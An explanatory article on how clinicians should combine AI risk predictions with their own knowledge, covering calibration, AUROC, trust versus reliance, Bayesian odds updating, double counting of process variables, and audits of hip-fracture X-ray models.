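# How clinicians weigh AI risk predictions built on patient and hospital-process data

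## What these models predict from and what well-calibrated trust means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some event later. Hospitals and general practices use these models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease, or pick out X-rays that probably show a fracture. Some models are short equations that a doctor could work out by hand, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. The clinician who receives the probability has usually formed a view of the patient already, and still has to decide what to do.

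Suppose a 72-year-old man arrives in an emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and new confusion. The doctor suspects a serious infection and orders blood cultures and a lactate test. An hour later the hospital's software shows a 30% risk of sepsis. If the model based this prediction on the man's age, pulse, temperature and the blood culture order, the doctor already knew all of its inputs, and one of them was her own decision. The prediction may still help, since a formula fitted to thousands of earlier patients may weigh those facts better than she does. But it doesn't give her a new fact about the patient, as a new laboratory result would.

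### Patient variables and process variables

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the current checklist for reporting studies of these models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. Inputs other than medical images are called covariates. An earlier document from the same project, *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, allows inputs in any form and lists their sources as the patient's history, physical examination, tests, and previous treatments. These sources include both facts about the patient and facts about the care they have received.

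A patient variable is a fact about the patient, such as age, body-mass index, a cough, or blood creatinine level. A process variable is a fact about what the health service did, such as whether the doctor marked an order urgent, what time a nurse drew blood, or which scanner took the image. A single test can supply both. A raised lactate is a patient variable, while the fact that somebody ordered the test at three in the morning is a process variable. The order is informative even if the result never comes back, because staff seldom order a lactate at that hour for a patient who looks well, so it mostly reflects a colleague's worry.

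Covariates reach a prediction by two routes. The simpler one is a list that the developers write. A 2026 Swedish study, *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, started from 139,980 variables in national registries covering 3,542,647 adults aged 50 and over. Without examining any patients, it produced one model with 2,500 of those variables and a smaller one with 35. A clinician can read through 35 variables and mark the ones she already knows. She will not do that for 2,500, though they are at least listed.

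An image model may have no list of inputs. Developers train it on thousands of X-rays labelled with the right answer, and it learns whatever patterns in the pixels go with that answer. Some of those patterns come from the broken bone, but others may come from the patient's age, which shows in the skeleton, or from the scanner, which affects how the image looks. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports the effect described in its title. A doctor may not realise that such a score depends partly on the patient's age and not only on the bone.

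### Reading a score on 1,000 patients

A small table can illustrate most of the terms used to judge these models. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 emergency patients turn out to have sepsis. Two models, A and B, sort the patients into the same three groups, but B assigns each group twice the risk that A does.

| Risk from model A | Risk from model B | Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis |
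|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 10% | 20% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 2% | 4% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| All patients | | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The alert threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the software sends an alert. At a threshold of 20%, model A raises 200 alerts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Lowering the threshold to 10% would catch 90 of the 100 septic patients but raise 500 alerts, of which only 18% would be correct.

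Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If model A is used at the 20% threshold on a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and it still flags the same share of septic patients (its sensitivity) and the same share of the others, it will give about 164 alerts, of which 12 are right. Nurses on that ward would see roughly thirteen false alarms for each true one.

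AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUC), is calculated without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs in the table, 71,000 count as correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 0.79. The Swedish hip-fracture model reached 0.89 for fractures within a year using 2,500 variables, and 0.88 using 35.

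Models A and B have the same AUROC because doubling every risk doesn't change the order of the patients. But only A has good model calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the 200 patients in the top group, 60 had sepsis, which matches the 30% risk A predicted and is half the 60% B predicted. With the threshold at 20%, B alerts on 500 patients, while A alerts on 200. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would be right on average but couldn't distinguish between patients at higher and lower risk.

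This also happens with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had compared on 2 million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and selected nearly twice as many men for treatment, based on risks that were too high. The paper also notes that systematic reviews find researchers check calibration far less often than ranking.

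Calibration also tends to worsen when a model is used in a new hospital. Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, laboratories measure differently, and a model too complex for its data learns noise, which makes its high risk estimates too high and its low ones too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high and too extreme. Yet 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, so anyone comparing only the disease rates would have expected the estimates to be too low.

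Changes in referral or treatment policy can also worsen calibration over time, and process variables seem especially vulnerable to this. If a hospital starts ordering lactate for every feverish patient, the order no longer indicates that a clinician was worried, and a model trained on earlier data will overestimate these patients' risk until someone refits it.

### What the clinician adds

Even perfect calibration describes only groups of patients. Suppose that 50 of the 200 patients to whom model A gives 30% recently had surgery, and that this fact was not among the model's inputs. If 30 of those 50 have sepsis, their risk is 60%, while the other 150 patients, who also include 30 cases, have a risk of 20%. The 30% score is correct for the 200 patients as a whole, but too low for those who had surgery and too high for the rest. A doctor who knows about the surgery has private information,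 meaning something about the patient that the model did not receive. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian to expect correct risks for every combination of a model's own inputs, and even that standard does not cover facts outside those inputs.

A well-calibrated risk prediction of 30% is exactly the right degree of belief for somebody who knows nothing else about the patient. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026), an essay on how clinicians should regard algorithmic output, argues that no conclusion about an individual follows from a population figure, because a model is validated across a population while the clinician must decide for one person. That goes too far, but the argument does show that the figure deserves less weight as the clinician learns relevant facts that the model doesn't use.

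Trust calibration is the match between how much a clinician relies on a prediction and how much reliance it deserves in that case. It differs from model calibration, which is the match between a model's predicted risks and what happened to patients, and which a statistician can check without studying clinicians. A doctor who has learned that model B doubles every risk, and who halves its scores in her head, has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Her colleague who ignores model A because a different product once let him down has badly calibrated trust in a well-calibrated model. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, describes the aim as confidence that tracks a system's actual reliability. The definition above is stricter because it applies to each case, and a system that is reliable overall may be weak for a particular patient.

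### Trust and reliance

Most researchers treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. The two often go together, but a doctor who thinks poorly of a sepsis alert may still draw blood every time it fires because hospital policy requires it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". A doctor may also say she trusts the alert but repeatedly override it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on advice when they should. A survey in which most clinicians report trusting a tool is therefore weak evidence that they use it well.

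Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust an algorithm. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, holds that a clinician can rely on such a system but cannot trust it. A burglar who has watched a house relies on its owner, Jane, to leave at nine on Monday, whereas a man in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years. On the accounts of trust that Hatherley draws on, the doctor has goodwill toward the patient, or an obligation that others can blame her for failing, and software has neither. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply that this argument assumes that trust holds between humans. They propose a thinner notion, "simple trust", in which a physician trusts a model when she relies on it without troubling to monitor it. Hatherley answers in his thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), that the burglar does not begin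 to trust Jane on the day he stops watching her house. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, thinks the word matters little, because people mostly care whether the system is reliable. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, now treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measure of how efficient that reliance is. Hatherley's burglar example is hard to answer as a point about ordinary language. But Ferrario and colleagues identified a moment that matters in clinical practice, when a clinician stops checking. Hanhart and Zohar build on this, arguing that if trusting means checking less, a course that teaches doctors to trust a score teaches the wrong habit. They would reserve trust for the developers, regulators and hospitals who can answer for a system, and ask clinicians only for calibrated reliance on its output. Both camps accept that clinicians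 rely on these systems and can do so well or badly.

Poorly calibrated trust can lead to over-reliance, which is following a wrong prediction when one's own judgement would have been better, or under-reliance, which is discounting a prediction that would have improved one's judgement. Experimenters measure reliance in different ways. In the older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe, anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice has over-relied, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing it. A stricter scheme, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice, because only then could the advice have changed the answer. The older scheme can make advice look more harmful than it was. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited novices, so the review is better evidence about methods than about doctors.

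Risk scores are also hard to check, because a single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If the man in the emergency department turns out not to have sepsis, his 30% score may still have been right, since a 30% risk means that seven in ten such patients do not have it. Researchers can judge the score by comparing it with how often sepsis occurs in many similar patients, or with a better-informed estimate.

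So for probabilities it is often more useful to measure how far people move. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a clinician's first estimate and the model's that she covers after seeing the model's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor first put the man's risk of sepsis at 10%, then saw the model's 30%, and settled on 15%. She moved 5 points out of a possible 20, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is negative if she moves away from the model's estimate, and undefined if the two estimates agreed from the start. Calculating it also requires a record of her first estimate. Experimenters can ask for one, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis did, but on a ward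 the doctor may well see the score before she has made up her mind.

The right weight also varies from case to case. If the model used a series of laboratory results that the doctor had not yet seen, 0.25 was probably too low. If it reached 30% largely because she had ordered blood cultures, even 0.25 may have been too high, since she would be counting her own suspicion twice.

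## What theory says about combining a prediction with existing knowledge

Probability theory gives an exact rule for combining a model's prediction with what a clinician already knows. The rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that he does not, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, in this case 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

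### Starting from the model's risk

Let x stand for everything the model received about a patient, and z for the clinician's private information. She wants the risk given both. Among patients who share the same x, Bayes' theorem gives two equations, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(disease | x, z) = P(disease | x) × P(z | disease, x) / P(z | x)

P(no disease | x, z) = P(no disease | x) × P(z | no disease, x) / P(z | x)

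Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes P(z | x) and leaves the odds:

odds given x and z = odds given x × P(z | disease, x) / P(z | no disease, x)

A well-calibrated model gives the odds of disease given its inputs. The clinician should start from those odds and adjust only for findings the model did not use. She does this by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a finding occurs in patients with the disease and in patients without it. If she has no information beyond the model's inputs, the ratio is 1 and the model's risk stands.

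The 200 emergency patients to whom model A gave a 30% risk can serve as a check. Of the 60 with sepsis, 30 had recently had surgery, as had 20 of the 140 without sepsis. The likelihood ratio for recent surgery is therefore (30/60) / (20/140), or 3.5. A risk of 30% is odds of 0.43, and multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 1.5, or a risk of 60%. This matches the direct count, since 30 of the 50 surgical patients had sepsis. The likelihood ratio for no recent surgery is 0.58, which lowers the risk for the other patients to 20%.

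It is easy to overlook that the likelihood ratio is conditional on "x", the information the model already used. Suppose 40% of patients with a hip fracture use a walking stick, against 10% of patients without a fracture, a ratio of 4. Many old people who fall use a stick whether or not they break a hip, so among patients of the same age who have also fallen, the figures might be 60% and 50%, a ratio of only 1.2. A clinician who applies the ratio of 4 to the prediction of a model that already used age and the fall will count part of the effect of age twice, even though the walking stick is not one of the model's inputs.

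### Counting a fact twice

Suppose 3% of the patients who come to a clinic for a hip X-ray have a fracture, so the starting odds are 3/97, or about 0.031. An elderly woman arrives after a fall. Her age and the fall together multiply the odds by 5, and the appearance of the image multiplies them by 3. A model that uses all of this information gets odds of 0.031 × 5 × 3 ≈ 0.46, a risk of about 32%.

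The doctor reads 32% and thinks, "But she's also old, and she fell." If the doctor multiplies by 5 again for these facts, the odds become 2.3 and the risk about 70%. Both facts are true and relevant, and the doctor has weighed each one correctly, but this is double counting because the 32% already includes them.

Now suppose the doctor also saw the patient walk in without a limp, which the model had no data on, and that this multiplies the odds by 0.3 in patients like her. The doctor should multiply the model's odds by that ratio, which gives 0.46 × 0.3 = 0.14, or a probability of about 12%. Few doctors know such ratios to one decimal place, but any value between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a probability between 8% and 19%, which is well below 32% and far below 70%.

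For the same patient, the right weight of advice varies with what the doctor already knows. A doctor who knows only the patient's age and the fall would put the risk at 13% before seeing the score. She has nothing to add to the model, so she should move all the way to its 32%, a weight of 1. If she has also seen the patient walk, her own estimate is about 4% and she should move to 12%, a weight of about 0.29. A doctor who always moved 60% of the way would rely on the model too little in the first case and too much in the second. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of advisers who use algorithms in American-style college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that shows this pattern outside medicine. People relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable.

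### Better weighting of known facts

A model can still be useful without adding new facts. Imagine a doctor who reads the image as well as the model does but thinks that age and a fall only double the odds of a fracture. She arrives at 16% where the model gives 32%. Both estimates use the same facts and differ only in how those facts are weighted. If the model is well calibrated, she should still move to 32%.

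The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared experts' informal judgement with formulas based on past frequencies. Meehl concluded that the formula would do at least as well as the expert under certain conditions, which Recht (2025) restates in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The question must have a small number of possible answers, the expert and the formula must receive the same data, and both must be scored on their average performance.

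The oldest study he found came from the Illinois parole system. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as age and work history, and added up the scores. He then compared his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. His method at least matched both psychiatrists. Of the men it predicted would keep parole, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists' predictions. Of the men it predicted would break parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for every man.

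Later reviews found similar results. Recht reports that Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons. The formula did better by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the formula and 10% the clinician. These are strong results for the formula on average, but nearly half of the comparisons in the larger review were rough ties, so the results support using the model's weights as a starting point better than they support the idea that clinicians are usually far off.

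Recht argues that the formula wins "almost by definition", and the reason is easy to see with the 200 patients at 30%. Score each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, with sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0. If everyone in the group receives the same prediction p, the average score is

(p − 0.3)² + 0.21

and lower is better. The best p is 0.3, the observed frequency. A doctor who has only the same data cannot tell these patients apart. If she follows her instinct and gives half of them 20% and the other half 40%, with no further fact to guide her, her average rises from 0.21 to 0.22. The same holds in every group of patients who share an x, so the best possible predictor is a table of past frequencies. Once the judges have agreed to score on averages, Recht says, they have more or less chosen the winner.

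This argument assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and that the formula comes close to the true frequencies, which requires enough data. Both assumptions may be false for a model fitted in another hospital.

An older objection is that frequencies should not be applied to individuals at all. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport wrote that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. In Allport's view, the delinquent is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and the causes lie in his own life. Hanhart and Zohar's claim that nothing about one patient follows from a population figure belongs to the same tradition. In 1952 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave what still seems the best reply, that if every patient is unique, the clinician's own experience of earlier patients is no guide either. Allport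 was right that knowing more about the individual would change the figure, which is a reason to add z to the estimate, as the odds rule already does.

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that clinicians sometimes have facts that a formula lacks. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. If he has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows about it should disregard the 90% figure and predict that he will stay at home.

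The broken-leg exception does not conflict with the rule, because the broken leg is private information with an extreme likelihood ratio. A 90% chance of going to the cinema is odds of 9 to 1. If a broken leg is 500 times less common among people on their way to the cinema than among people staying in, learning of one cuts the odds to 0.018 and the chance to under 2%.

The hard part is recognising a broken leg. Meehl, whom Recht quotes, answered that once a clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". Suppose a doctor sometimes notices something that persuades her to lower a patient's estimated risk from 30% to 5%. The true risk is 5% if she has spotted a real exception and still 30% if she hasn't. On the squared scoring above, she gains as much from each real exception as she loses from each imagined one, so her overrides improve on the model only if more than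 half of them are real. If the hospital's records show that one in five is real, the patients she picks out have an average risk of 25%, and the best use of her hunch would be to lower the estimate to that figure.

So a doctor can be right about some exceptions and still do worse than the model by overriding it too often. But a hospital that forbids overrides prevents the correct ones as well as the mistaken ones. Recht also lists the erosion of expertise among the downsides of relying on algorithms, which would be a problem here because a doctor who has lost the habit of examining patients has no z to contribute.

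### When a colleague's suspicion is news

Process variables complicate this because whether they add information depends on who reads the score. Take another feverish patient, whose age, pulse and temperature put his risk of sepsis at 10%. A doctor sees that his skin is mottled and orders blood cultures. Based on similar past patients, a model that receives the order triples his estimated odds of sepsis, which raises his estimated risk to 25%.

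The order gives no new information to the doctor who placed it, because she placed it in response to the mottled skin, which she has already taken into account. If mottled skin also triples the odds, her own estimate was 25% before she saw the score, and the model's agreement should not make her more confident. If she treated the score as new evidence and multiplied the odds by 3 again for the skin, she would reach 50%.

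A colleague who takes over at eight in the evening is in a different position, because she has read the chart but not yet seen the patient. From the vital signs alone, she would have estimated his risk at 10%. The model's prediction reflects another doctor's worry, so she should raise her estimate to 25%. But if that doctor also tells her at handover that the man looks ill, she should count the worry only once, because the prediction already reflects it.

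The first doctor knows why she ordered the test, and that reason isn't an input to the model. The 25% reflects the average reason doctors order cultures in such patients. If she ordered them only because a protocol required it, and saw nothing worrying, the order is not evidence of higher risk and she should go back down to 10%. If she ordered them because of a finding that multiplies the odds by 9, starting from 10%, the model has understated her evidence and 50% is right. In the notation of the rule, her reason is z, and its likelihood ratio has to come from patients who all had the order. The doctor who placed the order is therefore best able to correct a score that depends on it.

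### Correlation neglect

People may not make these corrections. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating pieces of information as independent when they partly share a source. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) demonstrates this clearly in experiments conducted mostly on students in Bonn.

The students had to estimate an unknown number from four equally accurate computer-generated signals, A to D. In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and their average, 7.75, was the best estimate. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw A's signal of 12 and three messages (10.5, 11 and 6), each the average of A's signal and one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knew that A was 12 could work back from 10.5 to 9. But a student in the second group who averaged the four numbers they saw would get 9.88,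 because that counts A's signal far too heavily.

Enke and Zimmermann measured this with a naïveté score, χ, that runs from 0 for full correction to 1 for none:

estimate = average of the four signals + (3/8) × χ × (A's signal − average of the other three)

The median estimate in this task was 8 in the group with separate signals and 9.1 in the group with overlapping messages. The true number happened to be 10, so the double counters came closer. Double counting is an error in reasoning, but it may well make an estimate more accurate in a single case, so learning from experience can reinforce it.

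In Enke and Zimmermann's appendix, the median χ over ten tasks was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate signals. The students fell roughly into two groups, with some correcting fully and others hardly at all. Tripling the payment made them take longer but did not reduce the error. But the size of the effect was not very stable, and the median was 0.24 when the experimenters repeated the overlapping version and let students decide how long to spend on the instructions.

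The error also depended on how hard the overlap was to see. With only two signals and one averaged message, the median χ was 0.00. When the experimenters kept two signals but added more messages built from them, the median rose to 0.25, even though the arithmetic was no harder. When the same students saw both the overlapping and the separate versions, which drew attention to the difference, most gave the correct answer, so they could do the arithmetic once they noticed it was needed.

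Guessing numbers is very different from judging patients, but the students' task was easier in one respect. They received a full description of where each message came from and had to pass a quiz on it, while a doctor looking at a sepsis score often has no such description.

### A model of clinicians' updating

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, built a model that separates double counting from simple reluctance to follow an AI. They developed it for an experiment with radiologists, and Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2023 as a working paper without peer review. The model adapts an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. Let a be the AI's prediction and h everything the clinician knows apart from it. After seeing a, her log odds (the logarithm of her odds, which turns multiplication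 into addition) are

b × log [ P(a | disease, s) / P(a | no disease, s) ] + d × log [ P(disease | h) / P(no disease | h) ]

The right-hand term is her own estimate, weighted by d, and the left-hand term is the evidence she takes from the AI, weighted by b. s is whatever part of her own knowledge she allows for when she judges how much the AI's prediction adds. If b and d are both 1 and s includes all of h, the equation is Bayes' theorem. It is then the odds rule in the opposite order, since she starts from her own estimate and adds only what is new in the AI's.

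Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b smaller than d, meaning that the clinician underweights the AI's prediction relative to her own information, and automation bias as b larger than d. Signal dependence neglect means that s is empty, so the clinician judges the AI's prediction as if she knew nothing about the patient and treats all of it as new information. Correlation neglect is a special case of signal dependence neglect.

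The table shows the difference for two versions of the hip patient. In both, the doctor knows her age and the fall, has no private information, and puts the risk at 13%. The model uses her age, the fall and an image. In one version the image is suspicious and triples the odds, and in the other it is reassuring and halves them. "Underweights" means that b is 0.5, and d is 1 throughout.

| How the doctor combines | Suspicious image (model: 32%) | Reassuring image (model: 7%) |
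|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 13% | 13% |
| Combines correctly | 32% | 7% |
| Underweights the model | 21% | 10% |
| Treats the model as independent | 70% | 28% |
| Treats it as independent and underweights it | 37% | 20% |

If a doctor's only error is underweighting the AI's prediction, her estimate falls between her original one and the correct one, so it is closer to the correct estimate than if she had ignored the AI. Underweighting also cannot make her decisions worse than they would have been without the AI. Let L be her own log odds, u the correct adjustment for the AI's prediction, b the weight she gives that adjustment (between 0 and 1), and t the log odds at which she would order a CT scan. Suppose she would not have ordered the scan alone, so L is below t, but orders it after seeing the prediction, so L + bu is at least t. Then u must be positive. Since b is less than 1,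 L + u is larger than L + bu and therefore also above t, so a doctor who combined the information correctly would order the scan too. The same reasoning applies when she cancels a scan. Whenever the AI changes her decision, the new decision is the right one given the information available. She will miss some changes she should have made, but in those cases she makes the same decision she would have made without the AI.

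If b is above 1, the guarantee fails, because she can overshoot the correct answer and cross the threshold when she shouldn't. The guarantee also requires d to be exactly 1, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate it at 0.88 for their radiologists. When d is below 1, seeing any prediction moves the doctor's own estimate towards 50%, even if the prediction adds no information. At 0.88, her 13% becomes 16%. If she considers a missed fracture six times as bad as an unnecessary scan, her threshold is odds of 1/6, or about 14%, so she now orders a scan even though the prediction added no information. This harm affects only patients near the threshold, so the result for pure underweighting is still a fair guide to most cases.

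Treating the model's prediction as independent of what the doctor already knows does more damage, as the reassuring image shows. A prediction of 7% is above the clinic's base rate of 3%, so it is evidence for a fracture to someone who knows nothing about the patient. But a doctor who knows about the age and the fall, and already puts the risk at 13%, should lower her estimate, because the image looked better than expected. If she ignores the overlap, she instead raises it to 28%, past her threshold of 14%, and orders a scan that she would not have ordered on her own or if she had combined the information correctly. Giving the model less weight doesn't solve the problem. Any b above zero still moves her estimate in the wrong direction, and a b of 0.5 raises it to 20%, which is still past her threshold. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any positive weights and any threshold, some combinations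 of signals will make a person's decisions worse if she neglects the dependence.

With the suspicious image, however, the two errors partly cancel. Double counting alone takes her to 70%, while double counting with half weight takes her to 37%, close to the correct 32%. A doctor who is somewhat sceptical of AI may therefore be unknowingly protecting herself against her own double counting. Training her to trust the AI more could make her estimates less accurate unless it also teaches her what information the AI has already used. The version of the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers contained both errors, so this matters in practice.

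The equation describes how a clinician behaves but doesn't explain why. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, she may be reasoning badly, or she may be reasoning well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. The radiologists in their study knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but many clinicians have not known what data their AI used.

### When the inputs are hidden or the risk is wrong

The odds rule requires the clinician to know what x contains. Suppose the software shows 32% for the elderly woman, and the doctor doesn't know whether it used her age and the fall. The right answer is 32% if it did, but 70% if the score came from the image alone, because the age and the fall are then new information. A doctor who still finds the two possibilities equally likely after seeing the score can do no better than the average, 51%, which is about 19 points off either way.

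When an image score partly reflects a patient's age, it repeats some of what the clinician already knows, and the amount of overlap probably varies from patient to patient. In their hip-fracture study, Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who combines such a score with facts about the patient.

A hospital can test whether a score already accounts for a fact such as age without knowing how the model works. The rule also works when x is replaced by the score, as long as the score is well calibrated. The likelihood ratio for age then compares patients who all received the same score. So a statistician can take everyone who scored about 30% and check whether the older patients had more fractures. If 30% of both the older and the younger patients had one, age adds no information to the score, and doctors should not adjust for it. If the figures were 50% for older patients and 20% for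 younger ones, doctors should still adjust for age. The check needs many patients and works for only one or a few facts at a time.

Developers could help by displaying the risk predicted from the patient's details alone beside the full prediction, which also uses the image. A doctor who sees 13% and 32% can tell that the image roughly tripled the odds, and can apply that increase to her own estimate, even if that estimate uses information the model lacks.

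The rule gives wrong answers when the starting risk is poorly calibrated. Model B, which doubles every risk, gives 60% to patients whose true risk is 30%. Its odds are 1.5 instead of 0.43, too high by a factor of 3.5. A doctor who correctly applies a private finding with a ratio of 0.3 ends at 31% instead of 11%. Her final odds are still too high by a factor of 3.5, because multiplying by a correct ratio does not correct the starting error. The remedy is to replace the displayed risk with the frequency that the hospital has observed at that score before adjusting for private information.

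If the hospital has not measured that frequency, there is less reason to start from the model. Meehl's argument applies to a formula that matches the frequencies among the patients at hand, so it does not cover a model whose risks are badly off for those patients, even if the model ranks them perfectly. An experienced doctor who knows how often her own patients have sepsis may then have the better starting figure, and could reasonably use the score only to decide which of them to see first.

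## What audits of patient records show about where predictions come from

A risk percentage doesn't show what information went into it, but researchers can work this out afterwards from a hospital's stored records. They remove one source of information, such as the patient's age or the order for a blood culture, and measure how much the model's accuracy drops. If accuracy falls to chance, the remaining information was of little use to the model. If accuracy barely changes, the model either didn't use that source or had the same information from elsewhere.

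Researchers audit a model by removing information it may rely on, and the method depends on the model. When the inputs form a list, they can retrain the model without some of them, or on those alone. An image model has no such list, so they test it on sick and healthy patients matched for traits such as age and symptoms, which prevents the model from using those traits to tell the two groups apart. If the software updates its score throughout a hospital stay, they can discard every score produced after doctors began to act. Clinicians don't take part in these audits, so the results show what information a score contains but not how doctors use it.

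### Matching patients in the hip X-ray study

Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays taken at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York between 2008 and 2016. About 3% showed a fracture, according to a program that read the radiologists' notes. The team also extracted five patient variables (age, sex, body-mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process variables, including the scanner, the department, the order's priority and the wait between order and image. A neural network pre-trained on everyday photographs converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The researchers reduced these to ten and used them in a simple regression to predict fracture.

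The X-rays contained a good deal of information about how and why staff had taken them. When the researchers used the same method to predict each of the 19 other variables, it did better than chance on every one. It told the two most common scanners apart perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and detected urgent orders about as well as fractures (0.79 and 0.78). Urgency affects the image only indirectly, through the patient's age and build and the scanner used, which probably differ for urgent orders.

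Many of the same variables also predicted fracture without any image. Process variables alone reached 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image and 0.79 for the patient variables, and adding the image to the process variables brought no improvement. The image model could therefore have reached 0.78 without detecting any fractures, by recognising the kind of patient who tends to have one.

To test this, Badgeley and colleagues matched each of the 207 X-rays with a fracture in the test set to the most similar X-ray without one, based on the variables they wanted to balance. If every 78-year-old woman who fell and had a fracture is matched to someone of about the same age who fell but had no fracture, recognising old age no longer helps the model, and it has to find the break.

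| What the two groups of X-rays had in common | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have detected a few fractures. But nearly all of its accuracy came from who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them. Matching on age and sex alone, as some earlier imaging studies had done, would not have revealed this.

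Such close matching does not ruin every model, though it may leave only the hardest comparisons. Gale and colleagues had built another hip-fracture model in Adelaide and reported an AUROC of 0.994. When Badgeley's team, which included Gale, put it through the same procedure, it scored 0.99 on both a random subset of patients and the fully matched one. The Adelaide records offered fewer variables to match on, so the test was somewhat easier to pass. But all the New York variables and the image together reached only 0.91, so a few unmatched variables in Adelaide probably could not have produced 0.99.

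The two models differed in ways that may explain the contrast. Gale and colleagues trained a separate network to crop each X-ray to the hip joint, which removed the edges of the film, where marks unrelated to the patient can reveal the scanner. They kept the cropped image at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, while the New York team shrank the whole X-ray to 299 × 299, small enough for a fine crack to disappear. Gale's team also had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, and labels partly checked by hand. The New York team had only 572 training images with fractures. Badgeley and colleagues chose quick methods because they needed to train many models for comparison, and didn't try to build the best one.

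Their result shows what can happen when the disease is hard to see in the training images and the circumstances are easy to see, but not how often this happens in products that hospitals buy. A buyer could check a product by asking its developer for a matched test like this one.

### What a simulated clinician lost

Badgeley and colleagues also asked what happens when a doctor adds her own knowledge to a score that already reflects part of it. They simulated the doctor instead of recruiting real ones. The simulation used naive Bayes, a formula that multiplies the evidence from each source as if the sources were independent, which is an error when they overlap. They compared it with a joint model fitted to all the same information at once, which could learn the overlap.

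With patient variables, the simulated clinician scored 0.84 and the joint model 0.86. Adding process variables raised the scores to 0.90 and 0.91. Both gaps were statistically significant but small, and in both cases the simulated clinician still did better with the image score than with the other variables alone. On these figures, double counting appears to do little harm.

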